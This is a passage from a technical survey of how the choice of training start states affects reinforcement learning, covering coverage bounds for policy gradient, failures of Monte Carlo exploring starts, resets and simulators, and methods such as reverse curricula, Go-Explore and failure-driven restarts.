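Agarwal and colleagues also proved a lower bound showing that methods guided by the size of the gradient need coverage. Their example is a long chain with the start at one end and the reward at the other, where one of four actions moves the agent towards the reward. Consider any policy that tries every action but chooses the right one less than a quarter of the time. With about 1,000 states, its gradient is smaller than 10^-119, although its value is at least 125 below the optimum on a scale that ends at 1,001. An algorithm that stops when the gradient is small would stop at this policy immediately. In even longer chains, many of the higher derivatives are tiny too, so also using curvature would not help. Methods that deliberately seek out unfamiliar states, however, can solve the chain with a reasonable amount of experience.

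Broad starts do not guarantee fast learning. Without the log barrier, Agarwal and colleagues proved only that softmax policy gradient eventually reaches the optimum if the start distribution μ covers every state. They suspected that this could take exponentially long, and Li, Wei and colleagues confirmed it with an example that has at most three actions per state, uniform starts and exact gradients. The example's mismatch coefficient is no larger than the number of states. Its important states form a chain, and policy gradient takes much longer to learn the right action at each one than at the state two places before it. The number of updates needed to learn the whole chain grows faster than exponentially with the effective length of an episode.

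### Optimisation and estimation

Natural policy gradient is the exception in the table. Its guarantee does not contain the mismatch coefficient, and the algorithm can train directly from D. For a softmax policy, each update has a simple form:

new probability of a in s ∝ old probability × exp(step size × A_π(s, a))

The visitation distribution does not appear in this formula, which is why the method learned so much faster in the two-state problem.

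This exception helps to separate two possible benefits of broad starts. They can help with optimisation, which is improving a policy when the advantages are known, and with estimation, which is finding out what the advantages are. Ordinary policy gradients can benefit in both ways, because broad starts produce data from more states and increase the size of the updates in states that the agent would otherwise rarely visit. Natural policy gradient does not need broad starts to increase the size of these updates, so it would not need them at all if it had the exact advantages.

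In practice, though, the agent has to estimate the advantages from experience. *PC-PG* (Agarwal, Henaff and colleagues, 2020) considers an agent that can only run episodes from one fixed state. Both ordinary and natural policy gradient may need a number of samples that grows exponentially with 1/(1 − γ) in this setting, and stronger guarantees exist if the starts have good coverage. With exact advantages, the number of updates for natural policy gradient grows only with the square of 1/(1 − γ). The difference comes from the samples needed to learn about states that the agent seldom reaches. According to *Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates*, the fast convergence of trust-region methods, which are closely related to natural policy gradient, also holds only when learning involves no estimation or approximation error.

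An agent can also get this information without resets. The algorithm in *PC-PG* builds a collection of policies that reach different parts of the environment, then uses the states they reach as starting points for further training. It needs only a polynomial number of samples, even though every episode begins in the same state.

Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues analyze policies that use shared features instead of a separate entry for every state. They divide the error in the estimated advantages into sampling error, which shrinks as the agent collects more data, and approximation error, which comes from the limits of the features and remains even with unlimited data. In their bound for natural policy gradient, the mismatch coefficient multiplies only the approximation error.

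A different number, κ, multiplies the sampling error. κ measures how well the training starts cover the features rather than individual states. With d features, some distribution over at most d² combinations of start state and first action keeps κ at or below d. With 50 features, that is at most 2,500 combinations, even if the environment has infinitely many states. A designer can find this distribution from the features alone, without knowing the optimal policy.

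Approximation error is harder to deal with, because more data from the same starts will not correct a model that fits those states well but is wrong in states the optimal policy visits. The choice of μ therefore also determines where a limited model has to be accurate.

In *Understanding the Complexity Gains of Single-Task RL with a Curriculum*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2023) study policy gradients estimated from samples. For one version of softmax policy gradient, the best earlier guarantee they consider requires a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of states. Their method trains on a series of similar tasks leading up to the hard one. For each new task, it mixes states visited by the previous task's policy into the start distribution, which lowers the mismatch coefficient. Under their assumptions, the number of samples required becomes polynomial. This improvement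 depends on more than the broader starts, because the method also begins each task with the previous policy's parameters, and the proof requires that policy to be nearly optimal for the new task already.

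## Where that argument fails

Kakade and Langford's argument gives no guarantee when one of its premises fails. In some problems, an agent that improves when started from μ then scores worse when started from D.

### States that look alike to the policy

In a task with ten states, each episode is a single step in which the agent chooses action A or B and receives a reward. In the evaluation start, the reward is 1 for A and 0 for B. In the other nine states, it is 0 for A and 1 for B. The agent's sensors give the same reading in all ten states, so its policy must choose A with the same probability p in each.

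If training starts are uniform over the ten states, the two objectives are

η_μ = 0.1p + 0.9(1 − p) = 0.9 − 0.8p

η_D = p

Training from μ pushes the agent toward B, which averages 0.9 from those starts, compared with 0.1 for A. But B scores 0 from the evaluation start, the lowest possible score. Because every increase in η_μ lowers η_D, more training lowers the evaluation score.

Kakade and Langford warned that the best policy for η_μ within a restricted class may perform poorly on η_D. Their bound still holds in this example, but it allows the worst outcome. A policy that could tell the states apart would choose A in the evaluation start, so always choosing B leaves an average available advantage of 0.1. The mismatch coefficient is 10, because evaluation always begins in a state where a tenth of training episodes begin. The product of the two allows a shortfall of 1, which equals the actual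 shortfall.

Now suppose that a share β of the training episodes begin in the evaluation start and the rest are uniform. The average rewards become

A: β + 0.1(1 − β) = 0.1 + 0.9β

B: 0.9(1 − β)

A is better only when β exceeds 4/9. When β equals 4/9, exactly half of all training episodes begin at the evaluation start, since the uniform draws also produce it occasionally. The score from D of the best policy for training jumps from 0 when β is 0.44 to 1 when β is 0.45.

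Kakade and Langford suggested such a mixture to help η_D improve during training. They expected it to change the final policy only slightly and did not work out how large β should be. If a fifth of the starts came from D, B would still score higher, at 0.72 to 0.28. The threshold also depends on the rewards. If B's reward were 10 in the other nine states, β would have to exceed about 0.9 for B to score lower.

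### What a larger network can fix

Tavakoli and colleagues argue that this problem is often mild in practice. Commonly used networks are large for many of the problems researchers give them, so they can often fit all the important states well enough, though Tavakoli and colleagues acknowledge that this is not guaranteed. They add that some bias may be worth accepting when an agent would otherwise struggle to learn any reasonable policy.

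Their own experiments kept the original starts and took only 10% of the training steps from restarted episodes. Scores from the original starts improved on all four simulated robot tasks. The restarts therefore did more good than harm there, but the improvement does not measure the bias, because better exploration could have outweighed it.

A larger network helps only if its input distinguishes the states. In the ten-state example, all ten inputs are identical, so no network could do better. The designer would have to add a sensor or train mostly from the evaluation start.

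### Monte Carlo exploring starts

Training can also fail when the learner has a separate table entry for every state and can start anywhere. The clearest examples concern Monte Carlo exploring starts, a simple algorithm that keeps an estimated return for each action in each state. It repeats four steps:

1. Choose a start state and a first action at random.
2. After that action, follow the current policy until the episode ends.
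3. Move the estimates towards the returns that the agent received.
4. Change the policy so that it chooses the action with the highest estimate in each state.

The name comes from the condition on the first step, that every state-action pair has a positive chance of beginning an episode. In the initial-visit version, the third step updates only the pair that began the episode. The first-visit version updates every pair that occurred, using the return that followed its first occurrence. The usual step size is 1/n, where n is the number of updates to that pair, so each estimate is the average of the returns used to update it.

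It is hard to prove that this algorithm finds the optimal policy, because the policy changes before the estimates have settled and each average includes returns from earlier policies. Richard Sutton listed the question as open in 1999, and his textbook with Andrew Barto calls it "one of the most fundamental open theoretical questions in reinforcement learning".

Several researchers answered it for special cases. John Tsitsiklis proved in 2002 that the initial-visit version converges to the optimum if every state-action pair is updated equally often. Wang and colleagues proved in 2022 that the first-visit version converges if an optimal policy never visits the same state twice. Delattre and Fournier (2025), in *Markov decision processes*, did not need this restriction, but their proof for the first-visit version requires γ to be below 1/2. At such discounts, a reward ten steps away counts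 for less than a thousandth of an immediate one. The proof needs this limit because one step multiplies errors by γ/(1 − γ), which is below 1 only if γ is below 1/2. They believed that the algorithm also converges for larger γ, but had no way to prove it.

### A trap in a ring of three states

*Exploring Starts Are Not Enough* (Oliviers and Vinnicombe, 2026) showed that exploring starts do not guarantee success for the initial-visit version. Its example has three states in a ring. "Move" gives a reward of 1 and takes the agent to the next state, while "stay" gives 0 and leaves it in place. Each action has a 0.1 chance of ending the episode, and γ is 0.9. The best policy is to always move, which has a value of 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.26.

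In 10% of episodes, the start is uniform over the six combinations of state and action. In the rest, it depends on the current policy. Suppose this policy stays in state 1 and moves in the other two. Moving from state 3 to state 1 then earns a single reward of 1, because the agent gets stuck there. Many episodes begin with this move, so the move's estimated value falls until "stay" looks better in state 3. Episodes then begin with "stay" in state 1, which earns nothing, until "move" looks better there. The mistake of staying has shifted from state 1 to state 3, and the same process shifts it to state 2 and round the ring again.

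The uniform starts and the randomness of the returns often take the learner out of this cycle and into the optimal policy. While it has that policy, all starts are uniform, so both actions get updates equally often. The learner then leaves the policy again because its step sizes are unequal. "Move" has had more updates than "stay", so its steps are smaller.

Suppose that both estimates are 1.615 and that "move" has had 200 updates and "stay" 100. Under the optimal policy, the true value of "move" is 5.26, while staying once and then moving is worth 4.26. An average update to "move" covers 1/200 of the distance to its true value and adds about 0.018. An update to "stay" covers 1/100 of the distance and adds about 0.026. "Stay" therefore overtakes "move", although it is the worse action.

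From one set of initial estimates, 99.6% of runs converged to estimates of about 1.615 for both actions in every state, less than a third of the value of always moving. The other 0.4% reached the optimal policy.

In earlier examples of this kind of failure, the starts heavily favoured whichever action currently looked worse. In this ring, the action that looks better gets at least as many starts as the other. The trap comes from the combination of how often each action gets updates and how large those updates are.

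### Correcting the step sizes

Oliviers and Vinnicombe's repair is to make the updates to rarely chosen actions larger. Let g(a|s) be the current probability that an episode starting in state s begins with action a. The new step size is

α/g(a|s)

where α is the same for every state and action and gradually decreases. If 90% of the episodes from a state begin with "move" and 10% with "stay", each update to "stay" is nine times as large relative to its error. On average, both estimates then move the same fraction of the way towards their true values.

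This prevents a worse action's estimate from overtaking a better one's, apart from the effects of noise. Suppose "move" has the higher estimate and both estimates shift a tenth of the way towards their true values. The estimate for "stay" can become the higher one only if "stay" has the higher true value under the current policy, so every change of policy is an improvement.

Noisy returns can still cause bad changes. But Oliviers and Vinnicombe proved that when the current policy isn't optimal, the next change has at least a fixed chance of being an improvement, and that an optimal policy has at least a fixed chance of staying in place for good. Because the number of policies is finite, the learner reaches the optimum and stays there with probability 1. The proof requires each state-action pair to keep a fixed minimum chance of starting an episode.

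The repair evens out the updates among the actions in each state, but some states can still get far more starts than others. *Convergence of Monte Carlo Optimistic Policy Iteration* (Oliviers and Vinnicombe, 2026) contains a companion proof for the simplest case, where the first action is chosen uniformly within each state and no correction is needed. Earlier guarantees also required equal updates across all states, which is unrealistic in a large problem. Chess has about 10^45 board layouts, but only tens of legal moves in each. Both proofs apply to tables of estimates. Oliviers and Vinnicombe also recommend the repair for problems that need a neural network, but have not proved that it works there.

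### The first-visit version

Counterexamples are harder to construct for the first-visit version, because each episode also updates the states that the agent passes through. Oliviers and Vinnicombe use a ring of 13 states with γ = 0.9999. "Move" gives a reward of 1 and reaches the next state with probability 0.51, and otherwise the episode ends.

Replacing the random returns and updates with their averages removes the noise. This version can provably cycle forever through 26 policies, each with one or two states in which the agent stays. The estimates converge to 1.97, only 4% below the optimal value of 2.05. But the policy can perform much worse than these estimates, since an agent that starts in a "stay" state earns nothing.

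The evidence for the real, noisy algorithm comes from simulation. Oliviers and Vinnicombe ran it 40,000 times for a billion steps each. They set the counters as if training were well under way, with M past updates to "stay" in each state and about twice as many to "move". The share of runs that escaped was about (2,200/M)^5.4, which is 19% for M = 3,000 and 0.01% for M = 12,000. They continued a sample of the trapped runs to a trillion steps, and none escaped.

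These results are strong evidence that the first-visit version can fail, but they do not prove that a run stays trapped forever. The start distribution was also unusual, because Oliviers and Vinnicombe searched for one that would sustain the cycle, and it changed with the learner's estimates. Delattre and Fournier's algorithm draws its start states from a fixed distribution, so the simulations do not rule out its convergence when γ is large.

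### Exploratory resets and local simulators

In the rings, a table could represent the optimal policy, but the algorithm failed to find it. In large problems, the learner often has to choose from a limited class of policies that may not include the optimal one. Krishnamurthy and colleagues asked how many episodes a learner needs to find a policy nearly as good as the best in its class, and whether resets reduce that number.

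Their hardest examples resemble a combination lock. Only one sequence of H actions earns a reward, and a single wrong action takes the agent off track. With two actions per step and H = 50, there are about 10^15 sequences. The agent could learn the right one step by step if it could recognise each state, but every state has so many possible appearances that the agent almost never sees the same one twice and cannot tell whether it is still on track.

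A simulator does not solve this problem by itself. Krishnamurthy and colleagues proved that the number of samples needed can grow exponentially with H even with a generative model, which lets the learner try any action from any appearance. A good start distribution exists for these locks, but the learner cannot find it because an appearance chosen at random has about a 1 in 2^H chance of belonging to a state on the right track. A local simulator also fails, since it is less powerful and can return only to appearances the agent has already seen. The result applies to deterministic algorithms that return a policy from the policy class, even if that class contains the optimal policy and every improvement the algorithm might look for.

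Exploratory resets give the learner a good start distribution, but they can also fail if the policy class lacks the optimal policy. In the proof, a quarter of the starts are in states on the right track, and half are in states off it, where the reward is 1 or 0 with equal probability. The remaining quarter are in decoy states, which the agent can never reach from D. The decoys work like the states on the right track, except that the final reward is reversed. The correct sequence therefore earns 1 on the right track, 0 from a decoy and 0.5 on average elsewhere. Its overall average is 0.5, the same as every other fixed sequence, so the learner learns nothing about the secret from these episodes. This happens even though the resets cover the states well, since no policy in the class visits any state more than six times as often as the resets start there.

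Having both kinds of access solves the problem. With a local simulator, the learner can return to the same appearance at the last step and try both actions. Which action earns the reward shows whether the state is a decoy. The learner can then work backwards from the end. Krishnamurthy and colleagues built an algorithm on this idea that needs only a polynomial number of samples. It builds a small model of the environment that predicts the return of every policy in the class. The guarantee covers environments with a small number of hidden states, where each appearance belongs to only one hidden state. It also requires broader coverage than Kakade and Langford's bound does. No action can lead to a state with a probability far above that state's share of the resets.

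The table shows how the worst-case number of samples grows with episode length. A "complete" class contains the optimal policy and every improvement the algorithm might look for.

| Access during training | Complete class | Class contains the optimal policy | Class may lack it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local simulator | Exponential | Exponential | Exponential |
| Exploratory resets | Polynomial | Unknown | Exponential |
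| Both | Polynomial | Polynomial with few hidden states | Polynomial with few hidden states |

In the unknown case, policy search by dynamic programming can fail just as conservative policy iteration can, but another algorithm might still succeed.

Local simulators are more useful when the learner knows something about values as well as policies. In *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning*, Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin (2024) gave the learner a set of candidate functions, one of which correctly predicts the optimal return from each action in each state. The learner can test a candidate by checking whether, on average, its prediction equals the reward plus its prediction for the next state. If the next state is random, the learner cannot tell from a single observation whether a mismatch is due to a wrong prediction or to chance. With a local simulator, it can return to the same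 state many times, take the same action each time and average the results.

The paper's algorithm, SimGolf, uses this test to eliminate candidates. It needs a number of samples that is polynomial in the episode length H and grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. It also requires that some start distribution covers the states that any policy might visit, though the learner does not have to know which one. This is consistent with the result about combination locks, because allowing for every possible lock would take so many candidates that even the logarithm of their number is exponential in H.

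SimGolf needs too much computation to be practical. Mhammedi and colleagues also developed a more efficient algorithm, RVFS, which requires stronger assumptions about coverage and the value functions. One version assumes that the best action in each state beats the others by a fixed margin, and another assumes that the learner can represent the value of every policy. Unless the learner also has a suitable class of policies, the trained agent has to use the simulator to choose its actions, so it could not be scored in an evaluation that does not allow resets.

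### Starts that could never occur

A designer can create decoy states by accident. For example, drawing a robot's joint angles at random may start an episode with the robot's hand inside the table. If Kakade and Langford's conditions hold, such starts mostly waste data, but with a limited policy class they can change what the agent learns. In the ten-state example, every episode ends after one step, so the agent never reaches the other nine states from the evaluation start, even though those states determine its policy.

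The choice of algorithm matters too. Krishnamurthy and colleagues describe a two-step problem in which the policy class contains the optimal policy but the starts include an unreachable state. Policy search by dynamic programming trains the last step first. At that step, the right and wrong policies look almost equally good under μ, so with a finite sample the algorithm can easily choose the wrong one. If it does, the wrong first action averages 0.75 under μ and the right one only 0.25. Even if all the starts are reachable, the number of samples this algorithm needs can grow exponentially with episode length.

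### Restarts without the agent's history

Restarting from states the agent has visited avoids impossible positions, but it can still put a policy with memory in an impossible situation. Suppose a sign at the entrance to a maze shows which way to turn at a later junction. The agent cannot see the sign from the junction, so it has to remember the direction. A checkpoint of the simulator restores the agent's position and the location of the reward but not the agent's memory, so an agent restarted at the junction has no record of what the sign showed.

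If the agent restarts at the junction with a blank memory, it can only guess. These episodes give it no practice at reading the sign or using what it has read. If the program keeps the memory from the previous episode, the agent remembers a sign that is wrong half the time. When nine in ten visits to the junction begin this way, following the remembered sign is correct on only 55% of them. The agent then has little evidence that the sign is useful, although following it would always succeed in episodes that start at the entrance.

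For such an agent, the relevant state includes its memory. A start distribution can cover every square of the maze and still never place the agent at the junction with the right sign in memory, which makes the mismatch coefficient infinite.

One remedy is to save the observations that led to each checkpoint and run them through the current policy before the new episode begins. Saving the memory's contents would be quicker, but they may no longer mean the same thing after further training changes the network.

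If an episode has a fixed time limit, the time already used is also part of the history. In one of Tavakoli and colleagues' methods, an episode restarted from a previously visited state gets only the steps that remained when the agent first reached that state. With a fresh time limit, the agent could learn a slow route from that state that it would never have time to finish when starting from D.

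## How exploratory starts are chosen

Kakade and Langford's bound gives a stronger guarantee when training starts in the states that an optimal policy visits, but a designer seldom knows those states before training. Practical methods choose starts using other information, such as the agent's past episodes, an example of the goal, a demonstration or a record of where the agent fails. They change the training starts but, with few exceptions, score the finished policy from the task's own start states.

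### Restart memories

The agent's own experience is the easiest source of new starts, because returning to visited states requires only local access. Tavakoli and colleagues tried three rules for choosing which remembered state to restart from:

- Every state in a memory of 20,000 recent states is equally likely.
- States with larger prediction errors are more likely. If the agent moves from s to s′ and receives reward r, the error is δ = r + γv(s′) − v(s), where v is its current estimate of value. The probability of s is roughly proportional to |δ|^0.4, so a state with ten times the error is about 2.5 times as likely.
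- States from successful episodes are more likely. The memory holds the episodes with the highest returns. The program picks one of them, favouring higher returns, and then picks a state from it at random.

The last rule could fill the memory with episodes that have easy goals. If the goal moves between episodes, an episode with an easy goal earns a high return, and restarts from it add more high returns for the same goal. Tavakoli and colleagues therefore store each restarted episode under the original episode that its start came from, and keep at most ten under each original.

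They tested the first two rules on simulated running robots that receive a reward at every step. Restarted episodes supplied a tenth of the training data, as in all their experiments, and lasted at most 10 steps. Scores from the original starts improved slightly for a two-legged robot that moves in a plane, and much more for a humanoid. Error weighting did slightly better on the planar robot, and uniform sampling did better on the humanoid.

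The hardest test of the return-weighted rule was a task called Thrower, where a robot arm throws a ball and receives a positive reward only if the ball hits the target. In all 42 runs with restarts, the agent learned to hit the target in just under half of the evaluation episodes. Without restarts, the agent learned nothing useful in 80% of runs, and in the rest it did about as well as the agents with restarts.

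However, Tavakoli and colleagues used only the runs that had hit the target in the first 50,000 steps, about one in ten, because early throws hardly ever hit it. The experiment therefore shows that restarts help an agent build on a lucky success, not that they help it find one.

### Reverse curricula

If the designer can supply a state in which the task is already complete, the agent does not need to reach the goal by chance first. *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* starts training next to such a state and moves the starts farther away as the agent improves. The method also needs a simulator that can begin in any state. Random actions must be able to lead from the goal to every relevant start and back, which rules out tasks with irreversible steps.

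Each round has three steps:

1. Take random actions from the current list of starts, which at first contains only the goal state, for 50 steps at a time. Choose 200 of the resulting states at random and add 100 starts from earlier rounds, so that the agent does not forget them.
2. Train the policy on episodes that begin in these 300 states with equal probability.
3. Keep the states from which the agent reached the goal in 10% to 90% of episodes. These become the next list.

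If the agent succeeds from a start less than 10% of the time, it receives too little reward to learn from, and if it succeeds more than 90% of the time, it has little left to learn. The success rates come from the training episodes, so selecting starts this way needs no extra data. New starts found by taking random actions are also sure to be physically possible, whereas small random changes to a robot arm's joint angles could produce impossible positions.

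Unusually, the evaluation starts are broad too. In one task, a robot arm must place a ring on a peg, and evaluation episodes start from any feasible arm position with the ring within 40 cm of the bottom of the peg. Baseline agents trained directly from this distribution succeeded in only about 10% of episodes, and in about 2% on a similar task with a key and a lock. They had learned to reach the goal only from starts very close to it, such as with the ring already on the peg. Agents trained with the reverse curriculum also succeeded from distant starts. When the method expanded from all recent starts, instead of only those in the 10% to 90% band, it learned more slowly but still beat the baseline.

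An average score over a broad set of start states can hide how little an agent has learned. The evaluation set for the ring task contained 39,530 states, and the ring was already on the peg in 5,660 of them. An agent that succeeded only from those states would score 14%.

### Working backwards along a demonstration

Random actions taken from the goal can lead in any direction, including away from the task's start, whereas a demonstration provides a single route between the start and the goal. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, used a demonstration for an Atari game in which random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps. They recorded a 15-minute game with a tool that let them rewind and correct mistakes, and saved the simulator's states throughout.

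Training begins near the end of the recorded demonstration. Whenever at least 20% of episodes match or beat the demonstrator's score for the rest of the game, the program moves the start slightly earlier, until the agent plays from the beginning. So that the agent doesn't start with a blank memory, the program first runs the agent's network over the stretch of the demonstration just before the start. The agent receives no reward for copying the demonstrator, so it is free to find better routes.

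The benefit is the same as in Kakade and Langford's chain, but Salimans and Chen also estimate its size. In a row of N states where a wrong action sends the agent over a cliff, random play takes on the order of 2^N steps to reach the reward, while working backwards takes on the order of N². With 20 states, that is roughly 400 steps instead of a million.

The trained agent scored 74,500 from the game's normal start, slightly more than the demonstration's 71,500. Adding up to 30 idle actions at the beginning barely lowered its score. But its average fell to 10,000 under "sticky actions", a standard test that disturbs play throughout the game by repeating the agent's previous action with probability 0.25 at every frame. The agent came from a single training run, which took two weeks on 128 graphics processors. Salimans and Chen found no settings that worked for the whole curriculum on two other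 Atari games, Gravitar and Pitfall.

When a task comes in many versions, their starts may also need to move toward the task's own start at different speeds. *Per-Context Reverse Curricula for Sparse-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Aphale and Singh, 2026) gives each version, such as a particular object and goal, its own series of start levels. When the agent often succeeds on a version, the start moves one level closer to the task's own start, and when it often fails, the start moves one level back. If neither happens for long enough, the controller tries a harder start. A designer can build the levels by hand or save states at five fixed points along a successful trajectory. Aphale and Singh score the agent from unassisted starts on versions it did not train on.

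They compared this method with training from the task's start on six navigation and manipulation tasks, and it improved learning on all six. In a simulated task where a robot must lift an object to a point in the air, the method raised the final success rate from 0 to 100%. In the easiest maze, both groups of agents finished at a little over 60%, but those trained with this method learned faster.

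A single shared pace often worked about as well as separate paces. It failed when Aphale and Singh combined easy goals on a table with hard goals in the air. The shared schedule gradually removed the assisted starts, and they were gone before the agent had learned the goals in the air, so it learned only the table goals. With separate paces, it learned both.

### Go-Explore's archive

If no demonstration exists, a program can search for one. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) describes Go-Explore, which begins at the task's start state and builds an archive of the states it visits. Go-Explore restores a saved state before exploring, which addresses two common problems: an exploring agent can forget how to get back to a promising area, and its random exploratory actions can prevent it from getting there.

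The archive groups similar states into cells. For Atari games, a cell is a small greyscale version of the screen, so frames that differ only in detail count as the same place. The search repeats four steps:

1. Choose a cell with probability proportional to 1/√(n + 1), where n is the number of times the search has seen it.
2. Restore the state saved for that cell.
3. Take random actions for 100 steps.
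4. Save a state for every new cell. If the search has found a better route to an old cell, such as one with a higher score, replace the saved state.

A cell seen three times is therefore five times as likely to be the next start as one seen 99 times.

This search produces sequences of actions, which can fail as soon as something unexpected happens. To obtain a policy, Ecoffet and colleagues use the sequences as demonstrations for a modified version of Salimans and Chen's method, with sticky actions during training. They score the policy from the game's normal start, also with sticky actions. They choose the best of several saved policies on 100 episodes, then test it on 1,000 new ones because its first score may have been due to luck.

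Go-Explore averaged 43,791 on Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 10,000 for Salimans and Chen's agent under sticky actions. It also beat the average human score on Gravitar and Pitfall. When its cells recorded the player's room, position, level and keys instead of a shrunken screen, its average on Montezuma's Revenge rose to 1.7 million, above the human record of 1.2 million.

Ecoffet and colleagues also applied Go-Explore to a simulated robot arm that receives a reward only for putting an object on the right shelf. PPO, a widely used policy gradient algorithm, found no reward in a billion frames of training from the usual start. Go-Explore produced a reliable policy in 198 of 200 runs.

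Another version trains a policy to travel to a chosen cell along the best route found so far, then explores from there, so it does not need to restore states. Travelling to the cell each time takes more steps, but the agent can practise under random disturbances from the beginning. This version averaged 97,728 on Montezuma's Revenge with the more detailed cells, and its score was still rising when training ended.

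### Choosing among the states of a demonstration

A simpler way to use a demonstration is to start episodes from randomly chosen states in it. *Snapshot Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2024) tested this on six simulated robots. For the first 100,000 training steps, new agents started from states that a previously trained agent had visited, and after that they used the ordinary starts. These agents did no better than agents that used the ordinary starts throughout, and on some robots they did worse.

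A hopping robot soon settles into a regular stride, so most of the saved states are nearly the same, and few come from when it is starting to move. To reduce this repetition, Zhao and colleagues grouped the states by the trained agent's value estimates and sampled each group equally often. They also cut the early training episodes from 1,000 steps to 100, so that the choice of start affected more of the agent's experience. With both changes, agents learned faster on all six robots. Shortening the episodes without using the saved states made learning worse.

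Mehra and colleagues tested a different rule, AuxSS, in a maze called Lava Bridge. A narrow passage with lava pits on both sides connects two large regions, and touching the lava ends the episode. The agent controls the force on a moving point and observes the point's position and velocity. It receives a reward signal only when it reaches the goal or enters a state that ends the episode.

The method needs a simulator that can start in the states of a demonstration. Mehra and colleagues had 500 transitions, or single steps, of expert data from three trajectories, and AuxSS drew its starts from a random 150 of them. Every state begins with a weight of 1. After an episode of length L from a state, the state's new weight is

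(H − L)/H

where H is the maximum length, 500 steps. An episode that ends in lava after 50 steps gives a weight of 0.9, while one that lasts 450 steps gives 0.1. The program also moves the weights of similar states towards the new value, and a small minimum keeps every state in use.

Short episodes suggest that a state is dangerous and that the agent needs more practice there. As the agent learns to survive in one place, its starts shift to others. Episode length is an imperfect measure of danger, though, because in a task where reaching the goal also ends the episode, quick successes would raise a state's weight too.

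Mehra and colleagues trained each agent for 300,000 steps and repeated each experiment with 25 random seeds. They scored the agents from the task's own starts and from a shifted set of starts elsewhere in the maze. The second score shows whether an agent can also solve the task from places where the expert did not begin.

Soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that uses no demonstrations, failed to reach the goal within the training budget. AuxSS learned faster than HySAC and JSRL, two methods that combine demonstrations with further practice, and it did better from both sets of starts. HySAC keeps the expert's data among the experience the agent learns from. JSRL lets a policy trained on the expert's data play the first part of each episode. AuxSS with 500 expert transitions matched or beat both methods with 7,500. Combining AuxSS with HySAC gave better scores from the shifted starts after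 less training.

Agents that learned only from recorded data were less robust. One such method, implicit Q-learning, did well from the task's own starts but much worse from the shifted ones. Two imitation methods failed from both kinds of start, even when trained on 7,500 transitions.

The comparison with HySAC and JSRL does not isolate the weighting rule, because neither method used the simulator's ability to start in arbitrary states. Mehra and colleagues therefore also compared AuxSS with three other ways of choosing starts from the demonstrations:

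- Uniform sampling was much slower and did not produce a good policy within the budget.
- Favouring states near the goal at first, then gradually evening out the probabilities, also did much worse than AuxSS.
- Fixed weights, based on how often a few random actions from each state end the episode, gave even faster learning than AuxSS early on. Later, scores from the shifted starts fell, because the weights did not change as the agent improved.

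A broad range of starts was therefore not enough on its own. Sampling uniformly from an expert's states is close to the choice that Kakade and Langford's bound supports, but the bound does not cover how long training takes. With uniform starts in Lava Bridge, the agent probably spent too many episodes in open areas where it had little to learn. This evidence comes from one small maze, so it does not show that episode length is a good guide for choosing starts elsewhere.

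Uniform sampling can work well when the designer chooses the set of states carefully. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robot arms on tasks such as picking up a table leg and screwing it into place. Their method, OmniReset, needs a target object, a workspace and a way to sample goal positions, but no demonstrations. It generates four sets of starts, in which the robot is reaching for the object, touching or nearly touching it, holding it in the air, or working with it close to the goal. A program discards physically impossible states before training, and each episode starts from a state drawn uniformly from the rest.

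OmniReset's agents solved long tasks without a curriculum and succeeded from a wider range of starts than the baselines. Their final behaviour did not have to include every kind of state they had started from. In a drawer task, for example, the robot learned to flip the drawer over and push it into the cabinet without ever getting a stable grip. OmniReset had advantages that the Lava Bridge agents lacked, including very large numbers of parallel simulations and a reward for moving closer to the goal. Its success does not contradict the maze results, but it shows that uniform starts are not always a poor choice.

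### Failure-driven restarts in a card game

In November 2026, Chen and Xie tested a rule that sends the agent back to the parts of a game where it tends to lose. Their paper, *Zero-Search Reinforcement Learning for Slay the Spire 2 with Failure-Driven Restarts*, describes agents for a card game in which the player builds a deck over three acts and fights increasingly difficult enemies. A winning game can take several hundred decisions. In an early measurement, the fight against the final act's boss accounted for 7% of an agent's decisions but 59% of its losses, so an agent that always started from the beginning got little practice at the fight where it lost most often.

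The simulator runs the game's own code and can reproduce any game exactly from its random seed and the player's actions. The program returns to an earlier state by replaying the actions that led there. Half of the training episodes begin this way if a saved state is available, and the rest are new games.

The method divides possible restarts into twelve situations. These are the start of each act and the first decision in a fight with an ordinary monster, an elite enemy or a boss in each act. When the agent loses a fight in a new game, that kind of fight receives 0.65 of a point and the start of the act receives 0.35, because earlier choices about the deck may have contributed. The program regularly halves the old totals and adds recent losses. If f is a situation's share of all points, its probability is

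(f + 0.02)/1.24

A situation with half the points gets about 42% of restarts, and a situation with no points still gets 1.6%. Within each situation, the program more often picks saved states from which the agent sometimes wins and sometimes loses.

Chen and Xie compared three methods: new games only, restarts spread evenly over the twelve situations, and failure-driven restarts. They trained each method on two of the game's characters, Regent and Silent, with three random initialisations per character, making 18 runs. All runs used the lowest difficulty and about 50 million training decisions. Each final policy played the same 1,024 complete games from the ordinary start. The table shows how many it won.

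| Character | Initialisation | New games only | Even restarts | Failure-driven restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regent | 1 | 74 | 54 | 99 |
| Regent | 2 | 60 | 54 | 94 |
| Regent | 3 | 80 | 106 | 131 |
| Silent | 1 | 114 | 72 | 86 |
| Silent | 2 | 28 | 53 | 40 |
| Silent | 3 | 29 | 35 | 46 |

For Regent, training with failure-driven restarts gave an average win rate of 10.6%, compared with 7.0% for each of the other methods. Its lead over even restarts ranged from 2.4 to 4.4 percentage points across the three initialisations. Training with even restarts was no better on average than training with new games, so practising a wider range of situations did not help by itself.

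For Silent, the averages were 5.6% for new games, 5.2% for even restarts and 5.6% for failure-driven restarts. The initial weights mattered much more than the method. Training from new games produced between 28 and 114 wins, depending on the weights. The failure-driven rule shifted practice similarly for both characters, and Chen and Xie could not establish why only Regent benefited. They also did not test whether Regent's advantage would last through longer training, and the best policies they released had trained on at least twenty times as many decisions.

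Restarts also required extra simulation. Each method collected about 301 million decisions over its six runs. The simulator replayed another 150 million decisions for even restarts and 135 million for failure-driven restarts, which did not count towards the training budget. Failure-driven restarts used less simulation than even restarts, so extra simulation does not explain why they did better. The comparison with new games is less equal, because the replay time could have been used to play more new games.

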